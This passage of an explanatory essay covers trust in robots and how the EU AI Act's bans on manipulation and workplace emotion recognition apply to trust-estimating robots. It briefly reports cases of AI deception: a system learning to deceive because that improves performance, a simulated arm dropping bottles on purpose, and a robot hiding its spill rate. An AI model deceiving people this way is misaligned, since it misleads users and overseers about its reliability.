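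Vinanzi and colleagues also recommend protecting personal data, auditing models for bias and testing them on a wide range of people. A model based on data from students might classify an older person's slow response as doubt. To catch such problems early, they suggest value-sensitive design, in which designers ask the people affected what matters to them before building the system. If a system rates people by their errors, its users should help decide which errors are meaningful.

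### Who benefits from high trust?

A company that sells robots usually wants people to use them, so it has a reason to seek more trust than its robots deserve. Everett and colleagues warn that developers can easily use research on what raises trust to make systems more trusted without making them more trustworthy. Even certification labels can help a company look responsible without changing much.

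Talking about trust can also shift blame. Everett and colleagues worry that describing AI as trustworthy moves responsibility from developers to the system. They cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when AI assisted them. The term "overtrust" could also be used to blame the user. If the robot scalds its owner, the manufacturer might say that the owner trusted it too much, even though the manufacturer chose the robot's voice, its advertising and what it said about its limits.

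Companies can encourage overtrust without measuring trust, by giving a robot a friendly face or running a misleading advert. An explicit trust target might make abuse easier to detect, because an inspector could read the target in the software and compare it with the robot's failure rate. But this would only work if companies had to show inspectors both.

### Reading bodily signals

A robot that estimates trust from skin conductance or brain activity may learn things that a person would rather keep private, because sweating is harder to control than answering a question or pressing a stop button. The problem is worse at work, where refusing a sensor might put someone's job at risk.

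The science of reading emotions is also uncertain. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* repeat concerns from the Act that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expressions vary. A robot could therefore invade someone's privacy and still mistake their excitement for distrust.

Bodily signals, such as sweat, might help a robot work with someone who has difficulty speaking. But there is little reason to measure them when the robot can get similar information by asking the person, or by noticing that the person has stopped it.

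### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists banned practices. It has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which adds bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, reports that the changes removed nothing already in force, so the earlier bans on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work remain.

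The ban on manipulation applies only if an AI system meets four conditions:

1. Someone sells it, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

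A robot may manipulate people even if nobody intended it to. The European Commission notes that an AI system may learn to deceive because deception improves its performance. The simulated arm that dropped bottles on purpose closely matches this description.

The fourth condition excludes many cases, however. The European Commission gives bruises and temporary discomfort as examples of minor harm, though it would take a stricter view if the person were a child or otherwise vulnerable. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover a robot that manipulates someone into wasting a few minutes, or one that fakes a failure so that someone doesn't get burned. People might still reasonably object to much of the manipulation that the ban leaves out, though consumer and data protection law may cover some of it.

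A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This could matter for care robots, but the ban also requires a substantial distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

### Is trust an emotion?

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this ban as covering emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Fatigue and pain don't count as emotions.

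The guidelines don't settle whether trust counts as an emotion. It isn't among the Act's examples, which include anger, surprise and satisfaction, but the list is not exhaustive and the European Commission wants it read broadly. The Commission also says that nobody should avoid the ban by calling emotions "attitudes", and gives the example of a system that detects an angry attitude. So a company can't assume that the ban doesn't apply just because researchers define trust as an attitude. A robot that uses a worker's gaze to predict whether they will step in might also be inferring an intention.

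Whether the ban applies may depend more on the type of data than on how trust is defined. The law firm Stevens & Bolton concludes from the guidelines that the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred without biometric data. It probably wouldn't cover a record of when workers stopped a robot, then, but it could cover a camera that interprets their gestures.

The table applies these rules to some examples. The judgements are tentative because authorities have to assess each case. The guidelines are also not binding, as the European Commission explains in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

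| What the robot does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Infers from a worker's face that they are angry, to decide how fast to work | Banned |
| Estimates a worker's trust from skin conductance, to increase output | Unclear, with a serious risk that it is banned |
| Does the same to prevent injuries | May qualify for the safety exception |
| Detects that a driver is tired, to prevent an accident | Not emotion recognition |
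| Estimates trust from how often a worker stops it | Probably outside the emotion ban |
| Infers emotions from its owner's voice at home | Not covered by the workplace ban, but high-risk |
| Hides how often it spills boiling water, so that people keep using it | Probably banned if serious burns are reasonably likely |

"High-risk" systems are legal, but their makers have extra duties, such as managing risks and allowing human oversight. The 2026 amendment delayed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as emotion recognition. Someone who uses such a robot privately at home has no duties as its user, but its maker still does.

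### Robots as machinery

Many robots also count as machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the 2026 amendment moved machinery to a "sectoral approach" to avoid overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery law. In their opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. The Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to machinery law.

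The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for convenience or user assistance don't count. A manufacturer might therefore call a trust estimator a safety feature to get an exception to the emotion ban, and a convenience feature to avoid safety rules. Regulators should require manufacturers to use the same classification for both purposes.

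Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The same problem would arise if a robot that adapts to trust stopped giving warnings because it estimated that a worker was already cautious enough. Investigators would need to see that estimate and the evidence behind it.
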